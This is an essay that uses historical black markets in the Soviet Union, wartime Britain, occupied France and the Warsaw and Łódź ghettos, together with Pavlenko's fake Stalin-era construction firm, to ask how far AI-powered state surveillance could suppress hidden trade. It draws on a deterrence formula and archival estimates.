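# What black markets under surveillance states suggest about the limits of AI control

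## The question and how hidden trade escapes punishment

A black market is the illegal buying and selling of goods that a government has rationed, price-controlled or banned. Black markets appear in most long wars and in most economies where the state fixes prices. They also appeared, on a large scale, in the societies that watched their people most closely, including Stalin's Soviet Union, East Germany, North Korea and the parts of Europe under German occupation. Those states had secret police, informants and files on private citizens, and in some places and years a court could sentence a trader to death. The trade went on anyway. One survey of emigrants, cited in Michael Alexeev's encyclopedia article *Second Economy*, suggests that Russian city households got roughly 27 percent of their income from private or illegal activity in the late 1970s.

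Historians have found it puzzling that so much trade survived under heavy surveillance, and AI gives the question some practical importance. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could produce a "true panopticon on a scale that we don't see today". A panopticon is a prison built so that one guard can watch every cell. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists surveillance among the technologies that might let a dictatorship last indefinitely, though it puts the chance of that outcome below 1 percent. Forecasters call this kind of outcome lock-in, meaning that important features of society become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Other researchers doubt that AI favours autocracies. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death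 sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) write that people often assume this without examining it, and they think the truth is more complicated.

Hidden trade is a reasonable test of such forecasts because it shows what millions of people managed to do against the stated wishes of governments that were trying hard to watch them. The test is limited, because buying meat under the counter is very different from organising an opposition, and whether the first ever led to the second needs separate evidence.

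### Terms

A surveillance state systematically watches its population through informants, files or machines in order to control it. The informal economy is all production and exchange that a state does not record, license or control, whether illegal or merely tolerated.

The term "second economy" comes from Gregory Grossman, an economist who studied the Soviet Union. An activity in a Soviet-type system belongs to the second economy if it is directly for private gain, knowingly breaks the law in some substantial way, or both. A family that sold potatoes from its own legal plot met only the first condition. A factory manager who could not meet his output target because the plan had failed to deliver parts might get them through a *tolkach*, a fixer who found supplies outside the plan. Kim (2011) points out in *The Unofficial Economy in Russia* that the manager broke the rules but may not have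 been seeking private gain. Speculation, the Soviet word for reselling goods at a profit, met both conditions. Alexeev notes that it was a crime only in socialist economies, so a fair amount of second-economy crime would be ordinary retail trade elsewhere. Much of the rest would be illegal anywhere, since the most common offence was theft from the state.

### From offence to punishment

The standard economic explanation for why people trade illegally under such governments starts from Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article that treated crime as an ordinary choice under risk. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of spending the same time and money on something else. If Y is the income from the offence, f the penalty and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). For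 someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this reduces to Y − pf, the income minus the expected penalty.

Becker's p lumps together everything that happens between the offence and the sentence. For a surveillance state it is worth pulling apart, because watching people bears directly on only one piece of it. Fear of punishment stops a trader when

gain < D × A × P × F

D is the chance that the state sees the trade, A is the chance that the official who sees it acts, P is the chance that this action ends in punishment, and F is the penalty, in the same units as the gain. A and P are each conditional on the step before, so the three probabilities multiply.

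Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trader stands to gain 100 from a hidden trade. The state sees half of all such trades (D = 0.5), officials act on 30 percent of what they see (A = 0.3), 40 percent of those actions end in punishment (P = 0.4), and the penalty is worth 1,000. The chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6 percent, which makes the expected penalty 60. That is less than the gain, so the trade goes on despite the heavy surveillance and a penalty ten times the profit. To stop this trader with the same penalty, the state would have to raise the chance of punishment above 10 percent.

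The gain in the formula must be measured against the trader's best legal alternative. For a hungry family, that alternative may be worth almost nothing, so the gain can be too large for any penalty to deter. People also respond to the risk they believe they run, so a secret police force that convinces everyone it has an informant in every stairwell raises D in practice without hiring anyone.

In the formula, doubling the penalty also has the same effect as doubling the chance of getting caught. Judges have long believed that certainty deters more than severity. Becker showed that in his model this is true only if offenders, on balance, like risk, and he thought the American crime data of the time suggested they did. Whether Soviet shop assistants liked risk is unknown.

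A government could in principle push all four terms up until nobody traded. The main obstacle is the cost of police, judges and courtrooms. In Becker's model, this cost rises with the number of convictions, which is the probability of conviction multiplied by the number of offences, so the same improvement in enforcement costs more when the offence is more common. Raising the chance of conviction by one percentage point takes ten extra convictions if there are a thousand offences, and 100,000 if there are ten million. Raising the penalty on paper is far cheaper. Becker suggested that this saving explains why many Communist countries of his day, like England and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, combined harsh sentences with a rather low chance of capture. He also listed technologies that make it cheaper to catch offenders, including fingerprinting, wiretapping and "computer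 control", and AI plainly belongs among them.

### Four reasons hidden trade survives

In the formula, a trade may survive simply because D is low. The deal goes unseen because it happens in a kitchen or a forest, or because the paperwork looks legal. A trade may also survive because officials take bribes, which lowers A. For example, a policeman may know about a stall and collect from it every week. Alexeev writes that Soviet corruption reached the highest levels of power and served partly to protect the rest of the illegal economy.

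There may also be too many offenders to punish. In this case the state sees the trade and its officials may be honest, but it has too few courts and cells, so P falls for the average trader. Prison makes the problem worse. Becker observes that a fine costs society roughly nothing beyond the work of collecting it, since the money only changes hands, whereas a prison sentence costs the prisoner's lost work plus the guards, the building and the food. A state that jailed a tenth of its workforce for buying food illegally would soon produce less food. Governments in this position tend to enforce the law selectively, leaving a widely broken law in place and punishing only the offenders they choose.

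The remaining possibility is that the trade is useful to the state, so somebody at the top has chosen, or at least accepted, a low A, P or F. Becker measured the damage from an offence as the harm to society minus the gain to the offenders, and for most of his analysis he assumed that more offences mean more net damage. That assumption can fail if we measure damage to the rulers' interests instead of society's. An illegal market that feeds workers the state cannot feed, or supplies a factory with missing parts, may leave the rulers better off than a successful crackdown would. Alexeev thinks the second economy often helped the planned one by improving incentives and moving resources to where people needed them, though he also lists drawbacks and calls the balance a difficult empirical question.

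Of these four reasons, only invisibility is a failure of surveillance. In the other three, the state can know the trader's name, address and prices, and the trade will still go on. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that for present-day autocracies "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who enforce can shirk, defect or disobey. Amodei accepts that today's autocracies depend on human enforcers, but he expects AI to remove that dependence.

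The distinction is not always clear. A policeman who takes bribes is also an offender, with his own D, A, P and F, so if his superiors cannot see the bribe, surveillance has failed one level up. Bribery and official tolerance are also hard to tell apart from outside, since in both cases a policeman walks past a stall and does nothing. Telling them apart requires evidence about who was paid and what orders were given, and for some countries that evidence is thin. Each historical case below ends with a judgement on which of the four reasons applied, and some of those judgements are firmer than others.

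### How researchers measure what people hide

People who trade illegally do not report it, so every estimate is indirect. Estimates of what sounds like the same thing can differ by a factor of two or three, partly because researchers use different definitions. Grossman's "second economy" includes resale, which adds value only if the goods reach someone who values them more. Kim's "unofficial economy" covers only production that should appear in gross domestic product (GDP), which excludes bribes.

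The best-known method for the Soviet Union was to ask people who had left. Millar (1984), in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR*, describes the largest American effort, the Soviet Interview Project, which questioned thousands of recent emigrants to the United States. Millar called them a "living archive", but a badly flawed one, because they did not represent the country they came from. A high proportion were Jewish, and Soviet authorities held back people they did not want Western intelligence or scholars to question. Emigrants who refused an interview most often did so out of fear for relatives still in the USSR. To get candid answers, the project used secrecy rules stricter than those in surveys of drug dealers, with a file in Canada that kept names apart from answers. Nearly 80 percent of the people it approached took part. These measures dealt with candour reasonably well but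 did not make the sample representative.

Such figures are rough. The 27 percent for Russia comes from the Berkeley-Duke survey, the only one of three major emigrant surveys that concentrated on the second economy; the other two gave figures about half as large. Kim cites emigrant-based estimates for Soviet urban households of 11.5 percent in the early 1970s and 33 percent in the late 1970s, and treats both as first approximations. These two estimates come from different samples and different researchers, so they do not show that the share tripled in a few years.

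Household budget archives are the main alternative. Soviet statisticians had families record their income and spending, and scholars later got access to the unpublished results. Kim used them to estimate that households did 23 percent of their spending in secondary markets between 1969 and 1990, equal to about 6.8 percent of official national product. These percentages measure the same trade against different totals, so estimates are comparable only when they share a denominator. In *Russia's Informal Economic Growth*, Shida also used declassified budget surveys and concluded that earlier estimates of Russia's GDP for 1960–1990 were too low by 12.6 percent on average because they left out informal activity.

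The archives are weak because families were telling a state employee about purchases and earnings that could be illegal, and because Soviet statisticians paid little attention to the theory of random sampling. In *Appendix D. Household budget data and consumption trends*, Hessler argues that the sources of error stayed much the same throughout the Stalin years, so the surveys can give a reasonable picture of trends among the core groups of urban workers even where the levels are off. That seems right for Stalin's time, but the trends are harder to rely on later if families became more or less willing to talk.

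Economists have also tried to infer hidden activity from electricity use. If power use rises by 8 percent in a year and official GDP by only 3, they attribute the other 5 points to unofficial production. Kim objects that electricity and output need not move together when prices and industries are changing fast, and that the method yields only growth, so researchers must get a starting level elsewhere. Estimates of that level for Russia in 1989 run from 5 to 18 percent of total GDP. Researchers dispute even the direction of change. Alexeev reports that the electricity method shows Russia's second economy growing by more than 80 percent between 1979 and 1989, while Kim's household budgets show no rise in its share of spending until the mid-1980s.

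Court and police files have a different problem, which the deterrence formula shows. A trade leads to a conviction only if someone sees it, acts on it and carries the case through to a sentence, which happens to 6 trades in every 100 in the worked example. If convictions double from one year to the next, trade may have doubled, but the police may instead have been ordered to run a campaign, or a bribed prosecutor may have lost his job. Police reports cover more trades because they come earlier in the process, but the men who wrote them needed to show results and sometimes had payments to hide. The files are much more useful for learning how a scheme worked than for estimating the number of schemes.

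North Korea has no open archive, so researchers rely on interviews with defectors. These have the same faults as the Soviet emigrant surveys, and they also overrepresent the provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggling was easiest. Most of the North Koreans who have reached the South came from those provinces, and a majority were women, who also did most of the market selling. Both facts probably inflate national estimates of market activity. Satellite images avoid this sampling problem because an analyst can count market sites in every province and measure their roofs year after year. But the images show only trade at fixed sites in the open, which the authorities have usually already decided to allow, and they don't show prices or what people sell from their homes.

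## Wartime black markets in Britain and occupied Europe

During the Second World War, governments punished much the same offence, trading food outside the ration, with very different severity. A British shopkeeper convicted of overcharging in 1941 usually paid a fine of less than £3. In Warsaw that November, the German authorities began executing Jews caught outside the ghetto, many of whom had gone out to find food. Punishments in occupied France fell somewhere in between. As far as anyone can tell, the black market was smallest in Britain, larger in France and largest in the ghetto, which is the opposite of what we would expect if severe punishment were the main thing that keeps hidden trade small.

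That doesn't settle whether severity deters, because hunger also differed enormously between the three places, and so did people's opinion of the rules. Britain, which was not a surveillance state, is a useful comparison because its government watched shoppers fairly lightly and most obeyed anyway.

### Britain

Food rationing began in January 1940 with butter, bacon and sugar. Meat followed in March, and margarine, cooking fat and tea in July, according to *Rationing in the United Kingdom*, a booklet by the Ministry of Food. Each household registered with one shop for most of these foods, and the shop's supplies depended on its number of registered customers. A grocer therefore had little to sell outside the ration unless he gave short weight or some customers left part of their ration unbought, as some always did because they could not afford it or did not want it.

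Clothes were rationed differently. From June 1941 each person had a yearly allowance of points, and every garment required a set number of points as well as money. The historian Mark Roodhouse, in *Rationing returns*, describes how a shop had to hand the points to its wholesaler in order to restock, and the wholesaler had to hand them to the manufacturer. A draper who sold a coat without taking points could not replace it, so nobody needed to watch his sales. The economist Brian Reddaway devised coupon accounts at ordinary banks, so that a shop could deposit its points and transfer them to suppliers by coupon cheque.

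This system checked that somebody had given up points for the coat, but not whose points they were. It was illegal to sell, barter or even give away spare coupons, but many people did. John Basnett, a jazz trumpeter, bought clothing coupons from women he met in pubs at lunchtime for sixpence or a shilling each and resold them in better-off districts for three shillings or three shillings and sixpence. He made a good living from this for a year or more. Working-class women with large families sold coupons to fellow factory workers and to the housewives they cleaned for. Roodhouse (2007) writes in *Memorandum submitted to the Environmental Audit Select Committee* that law enforcement found the ban impossible to police. People who broke it saw no harm in doing so, since passing on a spare coupon deprived nobody else of a ration.

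People also traded illegally in petrol, stolen coal and sausages that butchers kept under the counter. Some butchers sold horsemeat at a premium, and Roodhouse (2013) notes that customers who wanted a chop kept eating horsemeat until rationing ended in 1954.

According to Hansard (1941), the record of debates in Parliament, the Ministry of Food brought 25,219 prosecutions in the year to September 1941, and 94 percent of them succeeded. In 1942 it prosecuted 15,188 people, or about one Briton in 3,000 (Hansard, 1943). It had 948 enforcement staff (Hansard, 1945), a small number for a country of nearly 50 million.

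Most offenders received light penalties. The law allowed up to two years in prison and a £500 fine, but about 70 percent of the 7,751 successful overcharging cases up to August 1941 ended in a fine of under £3 or a dismissal under the probation law, and only nine ended in prison (Hansard, 1941).

In March 1942 the government raised the maximum sentence from two years in prison to fourteen years' penal servitude (Hansard, 1942). The Spectator's *Stiffening-up* (1942) welcomed the change and mentioned that some people wanted the death penalty. When an MP asked in June whether the black market had shrunk, the ministry's spokesman replied that it was too early to judge (Hansard, 1942). The ministry won 31,397 prosecutions in 1942, about a third more than in the year to September 1941, but the increase doesn't show whether the black market grew or shrank, because inspectors may simply have worked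 harder.

Nearly everybody broke the rules a little. In his London Review of Books review of Roodhouse's *Black Market Britain*, Bernard Porter describes how people graded offences from black through grey to "dirty white". Swapping coupons was grey at worst, while making money from stolen goods was black. Ministers and courts overlooked much petty evasion, and the authorities restrained inspectors who posed as customers. One Conservative magistrate objected to having to "imitate totalitarian methods in order to vindicate democracy". The government preferred to make examples of the rich and famous. The composer and actor Ivor Novello went to prison for fiddling his petrol ration, and the newspapers covered the case widely.

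In wartime Britain, serious evasion of rationing was much rarer than the opportunities for it. The best evidence in Roodhouse's *Black Market Britain* (2013) is that a large surplus of coupons stayed in circulation. There were buyers with cash and the police could do little to stop a sale, so a fully developed black market would have used up the surplus. Unlike a survey or a court file, this evidence does not depend on candour or police effort. Roodhouse attributes the restraint more to a sense of fairness than to patriotism or respect for the law. Official talk of fair shares gave people a standard by which they had to justify wanting extra, to themselves as well as to their neighbours.

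Roodhouse's overall verdict is that the British black market was "socially significant but economically unimportant". Naylor (2015), in a review of the book also titled *Black Market Britain*, suspects that this is right but thinks it can't stand much scrutiny, because Roodhouse's line between grey and black markets keeps moving. Naylor argues that all the small frauds and fiddles together might have been large enough to affect the war effort.

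### Occupied France

The Vichy government in France also promised equality of sacrifice but could not supply enough food. Mouré (2023) writes in *The Black Market in Wartime France* that the official rations were enough only for slow starvation, and that the shops often failed to provide even that. For much of the Occupation, an adult's ration in a French city was roughly 1,200 calories a day, about half of normal needs. In October 1941, a housewife in Nice told a friend that she had queued for three hours to buy one kilogram of chard for a family of five. Two of her friends had stolen bread, and she was struggling not to do the same.

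In France, the controls also turned ordinary habits into offences. From August 1940 it was illegal to buy croissants or freshly baked bread. The public came to hate the controls and sometimes attacked the inspectors. Reddaway thought a good rationing scheme should largely "enforce itself", as the British one mostly did.

Nobody knows how much food the French traded illegally. In 1942, regional directors of the Bank of France could not work out the ratio of legal to illegal commerce because the boundary between them had become too blurred. They judged that only a "slender minority" lived within the rules, and that most of those people were too poor to do anything else. The size of the law-breaking majority doesn't show how much food was traded illegally, since it would include both a family that bought an extra egg once a month and a family that ate black-market beef every night.

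Official prices are also a poor measure, because a shop that could legally charge a given price for butter might not have any. The Dutch-Paris Blog, a site about a wartime escape network, makes this point about rations and prices across occupied Europe. A ratio of black-market to official prices would therefore overstate what many families gave up by buying illegally, because they often could not have bought the same goods legally.

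People traded for several reasons. The historian Fabrice Grenard, whose work Mouré summarises, distinguishes families and farmers who traded for subsistence from firms that broke the rules to stay in business. He also identifies middlemen who wanted a profit, and a trade based on solidarity among people whom Vichy did not recognise or favour, including Jews, men hiding from the labour draft and members of the Resistance. A factory director who swapped finished goods for raw materials and a mother who bought extra milk were both offenders, but they had very different motives.

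The Germans also bought on the black market, with enormous purchasing power. Luftwaffe colonel Veltjens coordinated illegal buying for the German military, including purchases of toys, women's shoes and lingerie. Aspects of History's *Rationing and the Black Market in Paris During the War* describes purchasing offices that bought French goods cheaply with money Vichy had paid as reparations and resold them to the German military at a large profit. The military then billed Vichy, which paid a second time.

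The main difficulty here was enforcement rather than detection. The agency that policed prices, the Contrôle économique, knew about German buying and collected evidence that French officials later prepared for the Nuremberg trials. But German transport vehicles carried a standard pass that forbade French police to stop or check them, under threat of severe punishment.

Vichy also gave up on punishing much of the small trade. A law of March 1942 raised penalties for dealers but spared people who broke the rules only to meet their own or their family's needs. The law seems to have worked badly in practice, since several postwar writers on the black market complained that the state caught small offenders while big profiteers went free.

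Writers on the French black market disagreed about the role of bribery. Yves Farge, minister of food for most of 1946, and Jacques Debû-Bridel, who had been in the Resistance, both thought corrupt officials had protected the trade. Two former controllers, Jacques Dez and Raymond Leménager, gave more weight to incoherent laws, too few staff, German interference and producers who held back goods. Neither account is neutral, because Farge and Debû-Bridel wanted a purge of Vichy's administration and the controllers were defending their own record.

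### The Warsaw ghetto

Nobody could live on the official rations in the Warsaw ghetto. Yad Vashem's *The Smuggling of Food Into the Warsaw Ghetto* reprints an account by Emanuel Ringelblum, the historian who founded a secret archive there. He lists 180 grams of bread a day plus small amounts of sugar, jam and honey, and reports a calculation that official supplies met less than a tenth of normal needs. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 83,000 Jews in the ghetto died of starvation and disease between 1940 and mid-1942.

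Smuggled food kept many of the others alive. Ringelblum names five routes: through the walls, the gates, underground tunnels, the sewers and houses on the boundary. In one boundary apartment, smugglers set two barrels into the wall. Someone outside filled them with milk and grain and gave a signal, and an accomplice inside opened the spigots. Children carried much of the food because they could fit through holes in the wall, and those under ten did not have to wear the armband that marked Jews. Larger loads came through the gates, including a truckload of fish in December 1940.

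A common estimate is that about 80 percent of the ghetto's food came in illegally. The Holocaust Memorial Museum says the average resident subsisted on 1,125 calories a day in 1941, and the usual figure for the official Jewish ration that year is 184 calories. If the first number includes smuggled food, the other 941 calories, or about 84 percent, came in illegally. However, the 180 grams of bread on Ringelblum's list would supply about 400 calories, and the sugar, jam and honey bring the ration to nearly 600. If all of that had reached people, the illegal share would have been only about half. But it may well not have, as Ringelblum's own "less than a tenth" suggests. The safest conclusion is that smugglers supplied at least half of the food and probably a good deal more.

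Smuggling on this scale depended on bribes. Ringelblum noted that a tram conductor and a policeman together took 100 złoty a trip to let smugglers jump off with sacks of flour. The ghetto's Jewish police took 20 groszy (0.2 złoty) for each loaf that boys brought through holes in the wall. Bread then cost about 4 złoty a kilogram, so the bribe was about 5 percent of the price of a one-kilogram loaf. A ghetto document published by the Jewish Historical Institute describes, with heavy irony, how the police commanders held conferences to haggle over their share of the smuggling profits. Michel Mazor, who survived the ghetto, wrote in a book excerpted on getto.pl that people lived only because corrupt German sentries made smuggling possible. At first German officials also showed some tolerance, telling Adam Czerniaków, the head of the Jewish council, that they knew about the smuggling and were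 looking the other way.

Enforcement then became much harsher. The death penalty for leaving the ghetto took effect on 6 November 1941, and eleven days later the authorities executed six women and two men. Guards also shot smugglers at the wall without trial, including children of five and six. Some people stopped when the death penalty came in, including a former corset maker who reasoned that she had taken risks to survive and it made no sense to take them to die. Her friend, a mother of several children, carried on until she could not pay off an informer. The informer turned her in, and a court sentenced her to death. Ringelblum wrote that the smuggling "never stopped for a moment" despite the killings.

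### Severity, need and consent

Starvation limits how much a penalty can deter. According to a ghetto text in the collection of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, people at the wall had to choose between death by hunger and death by bullet, and they preferred the bullet. For someone in that position, the penalty in the deterrence formula cannot go any higher, so only a higher chance of capture can increase deterrence.

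A high enough chance of capture seems to have suppressed smuggling in the Łódź ghetto. Smugglers risked death in both Warsaw and Łódź, but in Łódź smuggling added almost nothing to the food supply after the first months. Warsaw's brick wall hid smugglers from the guards on the other side. Łódź had a wire fence that residents could not approach. Guards could see activity on both sides and had authority to kill anyone who crossed. Even the Jewish police had to stay 50 metres away at night.

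Smuggling flourished in Kraków while lenient Polish police guarded the gates. It shrank after June 1942, when German guards replaced them and German detectives began using paid informants and torture.

Smugglers risked death in all three ghettos, but the amount of smuggling varied a great deal. The main differences were how well the guards could see the boundary and how readily they took bribes. This supports the old view that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, but three ghettos are a small sample and they differed in other ways. Łódź, for example, received more official food than Warsaw. *The Supply and Distribution of Food*, a study of the three ghettos, puts the Łódź supply in May 1941 at 1,161 calories a head, if it arrived edible and was shared equally. People in Warsaw lived on about that much with smuggled food included. But people in Łódź were still starving,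 so they had plenty of reason to smuggle.

Trade also continued inside the fence in Łódź. People who could not smuggle exchanged their bread, meat and fat for larger quantities of vegetables, despite repeated calls for a ban.

Bread prices offer a rough test of whether the death penalty cut Warsaw's supply. If executions had driven many smugglers out of business, bread should have become more expensive. A kilogram cost 12 to 16 złoty during the shortage of May 1941, less in June, and 15 złoty in May 1942, six months after the executions began, so the price had not risen from one May to the next. But the test is weak, because by 1942 many families had sold everything they owned and could no longer bid prices up. The price did rise tenfold, to 150 złoty, when the mass deportations began that July.

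| Place | Punishment | Official food | Public view of the rules | Illegal trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Usually small fines; maximum of 14 years from 1942 | Adequate and reliable | Broadly fair | Very common, probably small in volume |
| Occupied France | Harsher for dealers; family buyers spared from 1942 | Roughly 1,200 calories, often undelivered | Unfair | Most of the population; volume unknown |
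| Warsaw ghetto | Death from late 1941 | Between about 180 and 600 calories | No consent | At least half of all food |
| Łódź ghetto | Death | About 1,160 calories | No consent | Little smuggling; rations traded inside |

The entries in the last column cannot be properly ranked because they measure different things. The British entry is a historian's judgement about volume, the French entry is a share of people, and the Warsaw entry is a share of food. Illegal trade was clearly far more important in the Warsaw ghetto than in Britain, and France was probably in between. However, this evidence does not show whether France's black market was two or ten times the size of Britain's, relative to the economy.

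The size of the black market tracked need most closely. Britain could guarantee everyone an adequate minimum diet, so illegal food was an extra there, whereas in Warsaw it was most of what people ate. The effect of public consent is harder to judge because consent depends partly on need. A government that can't honour its ration cards soon loses public support for rationing.

France after the Liberation helps a little to separate the effects of shortage from those of the regime. The Germans left in 1944 and Vichy fell, yet Mouré finds that the black market kept growing. British visitors in early 1945 reported that France could not exist without it. Food was still short, which suggests that shortage mattered more than who was in power. But Debû-Bridel believed that Vichy's officials and methods had stayed in place, so public resentment of the controls may have survived too.

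Still, adequate rations gave people in Britain less reason to buy illegally, but they don't explain why so many coupons went unsold when selling them was easy money and carried little risk. Explaining that seems to require some version of Roodhouse's fairness argument. If he is right, the black market should have grown as people tired of rationing after the war, but the ministry prosecuted 10,186 people in 1948, a third fewer than in 1942 (Hansard, 1949). Prosecutions may have fallen because inspectors became less zealous, but Naylor also complains that Roodhouse's account of fading commitment after the war rests more on supposition than on fact.

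Roodhouse's memorandum also suggests that surveillance can reduce consent. Between 1942 and 1944, he writes, undercover policing of minor offences and harsh sentences for technical ones threatened to undermine support for food rationing. He does not measure the effect, but it is plausible that watching people more closely makes them less willing to obey. That would be a risk for a government that relies on willing obedience, but not for the German administration in Warsaw, which had none.

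Nazi Germany would be a good further test, because it combined a secret police and harsh penalties with food taken from the countries it had conquered. Mouré notes that black markets developed there too, but without an estimate of their size, it is hard to tell what limited them.

### Why the trade survived in each place

Most illegal trade in Britain was hard to see because a coupon could change hands in a pub or a kitchen. The coupon trade also involved too many people for the police to control. Ministers tolerated petty offences partly because a crackdown would have lost them public goodwill, so tolerance was also mildly useful to them.

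The black market survived in France partly because there were too many offenders to punish and because the occupiers protected the part of the trade that was useful to them. Both reasons are well documented. Concealment also helped, since the trade left no accounts, but by 1942 the Bank of France's directors were describing illegal buying as normal daily practice. It is uncertain how much bribery mattered.

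Bribery is the best-supported explanation for the black market's survival in the Warsaw ghetto, followed by concealment behind the wall. German tolerance also helped early on but did not last. The number of offenders never held back the German authorities in Warsaw as it did the French police. The Germans did not need the ghetto's people alive, and in the summer of 1942 they sent most of them to the death camp at Treblinka.

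## A private company hidden inside Stalin's state

Most of the wartime black market consisted of small deals that were over in minutes. Nikolai Pavlenko's business was much bigger and much easier to find. From 1948 to 1952, the last years of Stalin's rule, he ran an illegal private construction company with hundreds of employees, accounts at the state bank and armed guards in uniform. The company posed as a military unit, and the authorities took more than four years to realise that it was private.

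The historian Oleg Khlevniuk reconstructed the case from newly accessible archives. *The Pavlenko Construction Enterprise* (Khlevniuk, 2019) describes it as the largest illegal private enterprise currently known from the Stalin period, and he later wrote a book about it, *Corporation of Impostors* (2023). Journalists and film-makers had already told the story many times, and a review of the book, *Играя в прятки с Левиафаном* ("Playing Hide and Seek with Leviathan") (Orav, 2024), notes that some of their work was poor. Several of the most colourful details come only from these earlier accounts.

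### The wartime unit and the postwar firm

Pavlenko forged the papers for his first military construction unit, UVSR-5, in 1942. The fullest description of how he did it is in *Egy szovjet fiktív katonai magánvállalkozás és a „valódi” szovjet James Bond története* (Deák, 2025), the Hungarian article that relies largely on press accounts. In this version, Pavlenko had deserted from the army in October 1941 and settled in Kalinin, north-west of Moscow. A fellow deserter who had been a woodcarver cut a military seal from the heel of a rubber boot. Pavlenko got a print worker drunk and came away with bundles of official forms. The town commandant then sent him soldiers who had lost their units or just left hospital, and they did not know their new unit was fake.

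Pavlenko supposedly asked the secret police to vet his recruits. If so, the police checked men named in a letter from a unit that did not exist. Deák's details need some caution, because he describes investigators writing to the KGB in 1952, and the agency did not get that name until 1954.

After the war Pavlenko ran a legal building cooperative in Kalinin. He then used a fake seal and stamp to create Military Construction Administration No. 1, supposedly part of the defence ministry, according to a summary of Khlevniuk's article on IQ.HSE, a research website of HSE University in Moscow. A coal-mining trust in Lvov, in western Ukraine, gave him his first road contract, worth 350,000 to 400,000 rubles. He bought materials and equipment, opened bank accounts, finished the job and looked for more work.

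By 1952 the firm had won 64 contracts with state bodies, worth 38 million rubles in total, and had branches in 32 cities and towns. It built dozens of roads and railways. Orav reports that Khlevniuk calculated it produced noticeably more per worker than the average state builder. That comparison may overstate the firm's productivity, because it measures output by the value of the work and Pavlenko's accountants overstated costs. But state builders padded their accounts too, and the firm did deliver the roads to its clients.

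### Exposure and trial

In 1952 a dissatisfied employee complained to Moscow. In Deák's version, the firm had sold its workers state bonds, as real employers were under pressure to do, and had cheated one worker. Investigators asked the ministries about the unit, and none had a record of it. On 14 November 1952 the authorities raided several sites at once and detained more than 400 people. They seized 62 lorries, three light machine guns, eight submachine guns and 25 rifles and carbines.

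The prosecutor general sent Stalin a report with a photograph of the firm's men in uniform. Nobody knows how he reacted. The trial began in November 1954, after Stalin's death, and ran behind closed doors until April 1955. Most of the charges were economic, such as forgery, illegal business and inflated expenses, but prosecutors also brought political charges. They could not prove espionage, but the court found that the defendants had tried to undermine Soviet industry for counter-revolutionary purposes. It sentenced sixteen associates to between five and 25 years and Pavlenko to death. A firing squad shot him in 1955.

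Deák puts the state's loss at 38.7 million rubles, which is almost exactly the total value of the contracts. The investigators seem to have counted everything the clients paid as a loss, as if the clients had received nothing in return. Pavlenko similarly complained in his plea for mercy that the court had decided the workers did the building and he had contributed no useful labour.

### Why the firm went unseen

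Pavlenko's deception began with a round seal. *Secrecy and Transaction Costs* (Harrison, 2010) explains that in Soviet offices even a signed original document had no legal force without one. Someone with a convincing seal could therefore give himself a rank, sign a contract or write to a bank.

The military cover then discouraged questions. Under a need-to-know rule, Soviet officials had a right to information only if a superior decided that their job required it. A 1947 law added severe penalties for carelessly revealing state secrets. A mine director who asked a military builder where its headquarters were, or how many men it had, might be asking for a state secret, and he had little to gain from the answer.

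That is an inference about motives, and Khlevniuk also offers a less dramatic explanation, which he calls network trust. Officials dealt with people whom other officials already dealt with, because checking everyone would have taken too long. According to Orav, they did not ask Pavlenko or his representatives for their papers. Once he had a few respectable clients and sat with local leaders at parades, his reputation probably won him more trust than the seal did.

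The clients also badly needed construction after the war and were fairly free to choose their contractors. The victim of an ordinary fraud eventually notices that something is missing and complains. Pavlenko's clients got a finished road, usually on time and within budget, so they had no reason to complain.

The payments looked normal because a real state enterprise was paying for real work under a written contract, through the state bank. The bank could check that the name on a payment matched the name on the account, but Pavlenko had opened the account under the false name, so the two matched. The check could catch a clerical error, but it could not show whether the unit existed.

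Only a small circle inside the firm knew the truth. Pavlenko recruited relatives, old colleagues and people with recent criminal records, who got clean papers in return for loyalty. Everyone else thought they worked for the military. Managers held the employees' passports, which made it hard to leave, and military discipline discouraged gossip.

Pavlenko also bribed bank managers, police chiefs and Communist Party secretaries, sometimes with cars. IQ.HSE reports that he did this to get materials and equipment, not to hide that the firm was fake. In the Soviet economy, a signed and paid contract did not guarantee delivery, so managers of real state enterprises paid bribes too. The officials who took Pavlenko's bribes could therefore know that he was corrupt without suspecting that his unit was fake.

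The checks on the firm must have been weak for it to get through 64 contracts. If each contract had carried an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, the firm would have had less than a 4 percent chance of getting through them all. At 1 percent per contract, its odds would have been slightly better than even. This calculation somewhat overstates how weak the checks were, because historians would be much less likely to write about a similar firm that the police caught after its second contract. Still, the chance that any one client would discover the truth was probably very small.

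### What secrecy cost the state

The economic historian Mark Harrison has a broader explanation for why a state with so many files could miss something like this. He argues in *Secret Leviathan* that secrecy protected the Soviet regime but, beyond a certain point, made the state less capable. Leaders who decide things in secret are safer from critics and rivals, but the same secrecy rules keep officials from getting information they need to do their jobs.

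In August 1948, for example, the finance ministry was preparing the national budget and asked the interior ministry to confirm how many prisoners and guards it had to pay for. The interior ministry refused, because too many finance and bank staff would have seen the figures. Tracking secret documents also took a lot of work. Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, found that at least a third of the Lithuanian KGB's archived paperwork from 1954 to 1982 came from the system for tracking secret papers, though he warns that other offices may have been different.

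While Pavlenko's invented military unit was collecting its fees through the state bank, real labour camps were struggling to pay their bills. In 1949 the interior ministry told the camps to identify themselves by mailbox numbers in non-secret correspondence, so as to hide their locations. The state bank, which held their accounts under their full names, began refusing payments because the numbers did not match. The camps could not explain the mismatch without disclosing a state secret, even though the bank already had the names. In Moldavia, a fuel supplier returned a camp administration's orders because they were secret, and the rules allowed it to accept secret orders only from military units. More than a year later, officials were still circulating draft decrees.

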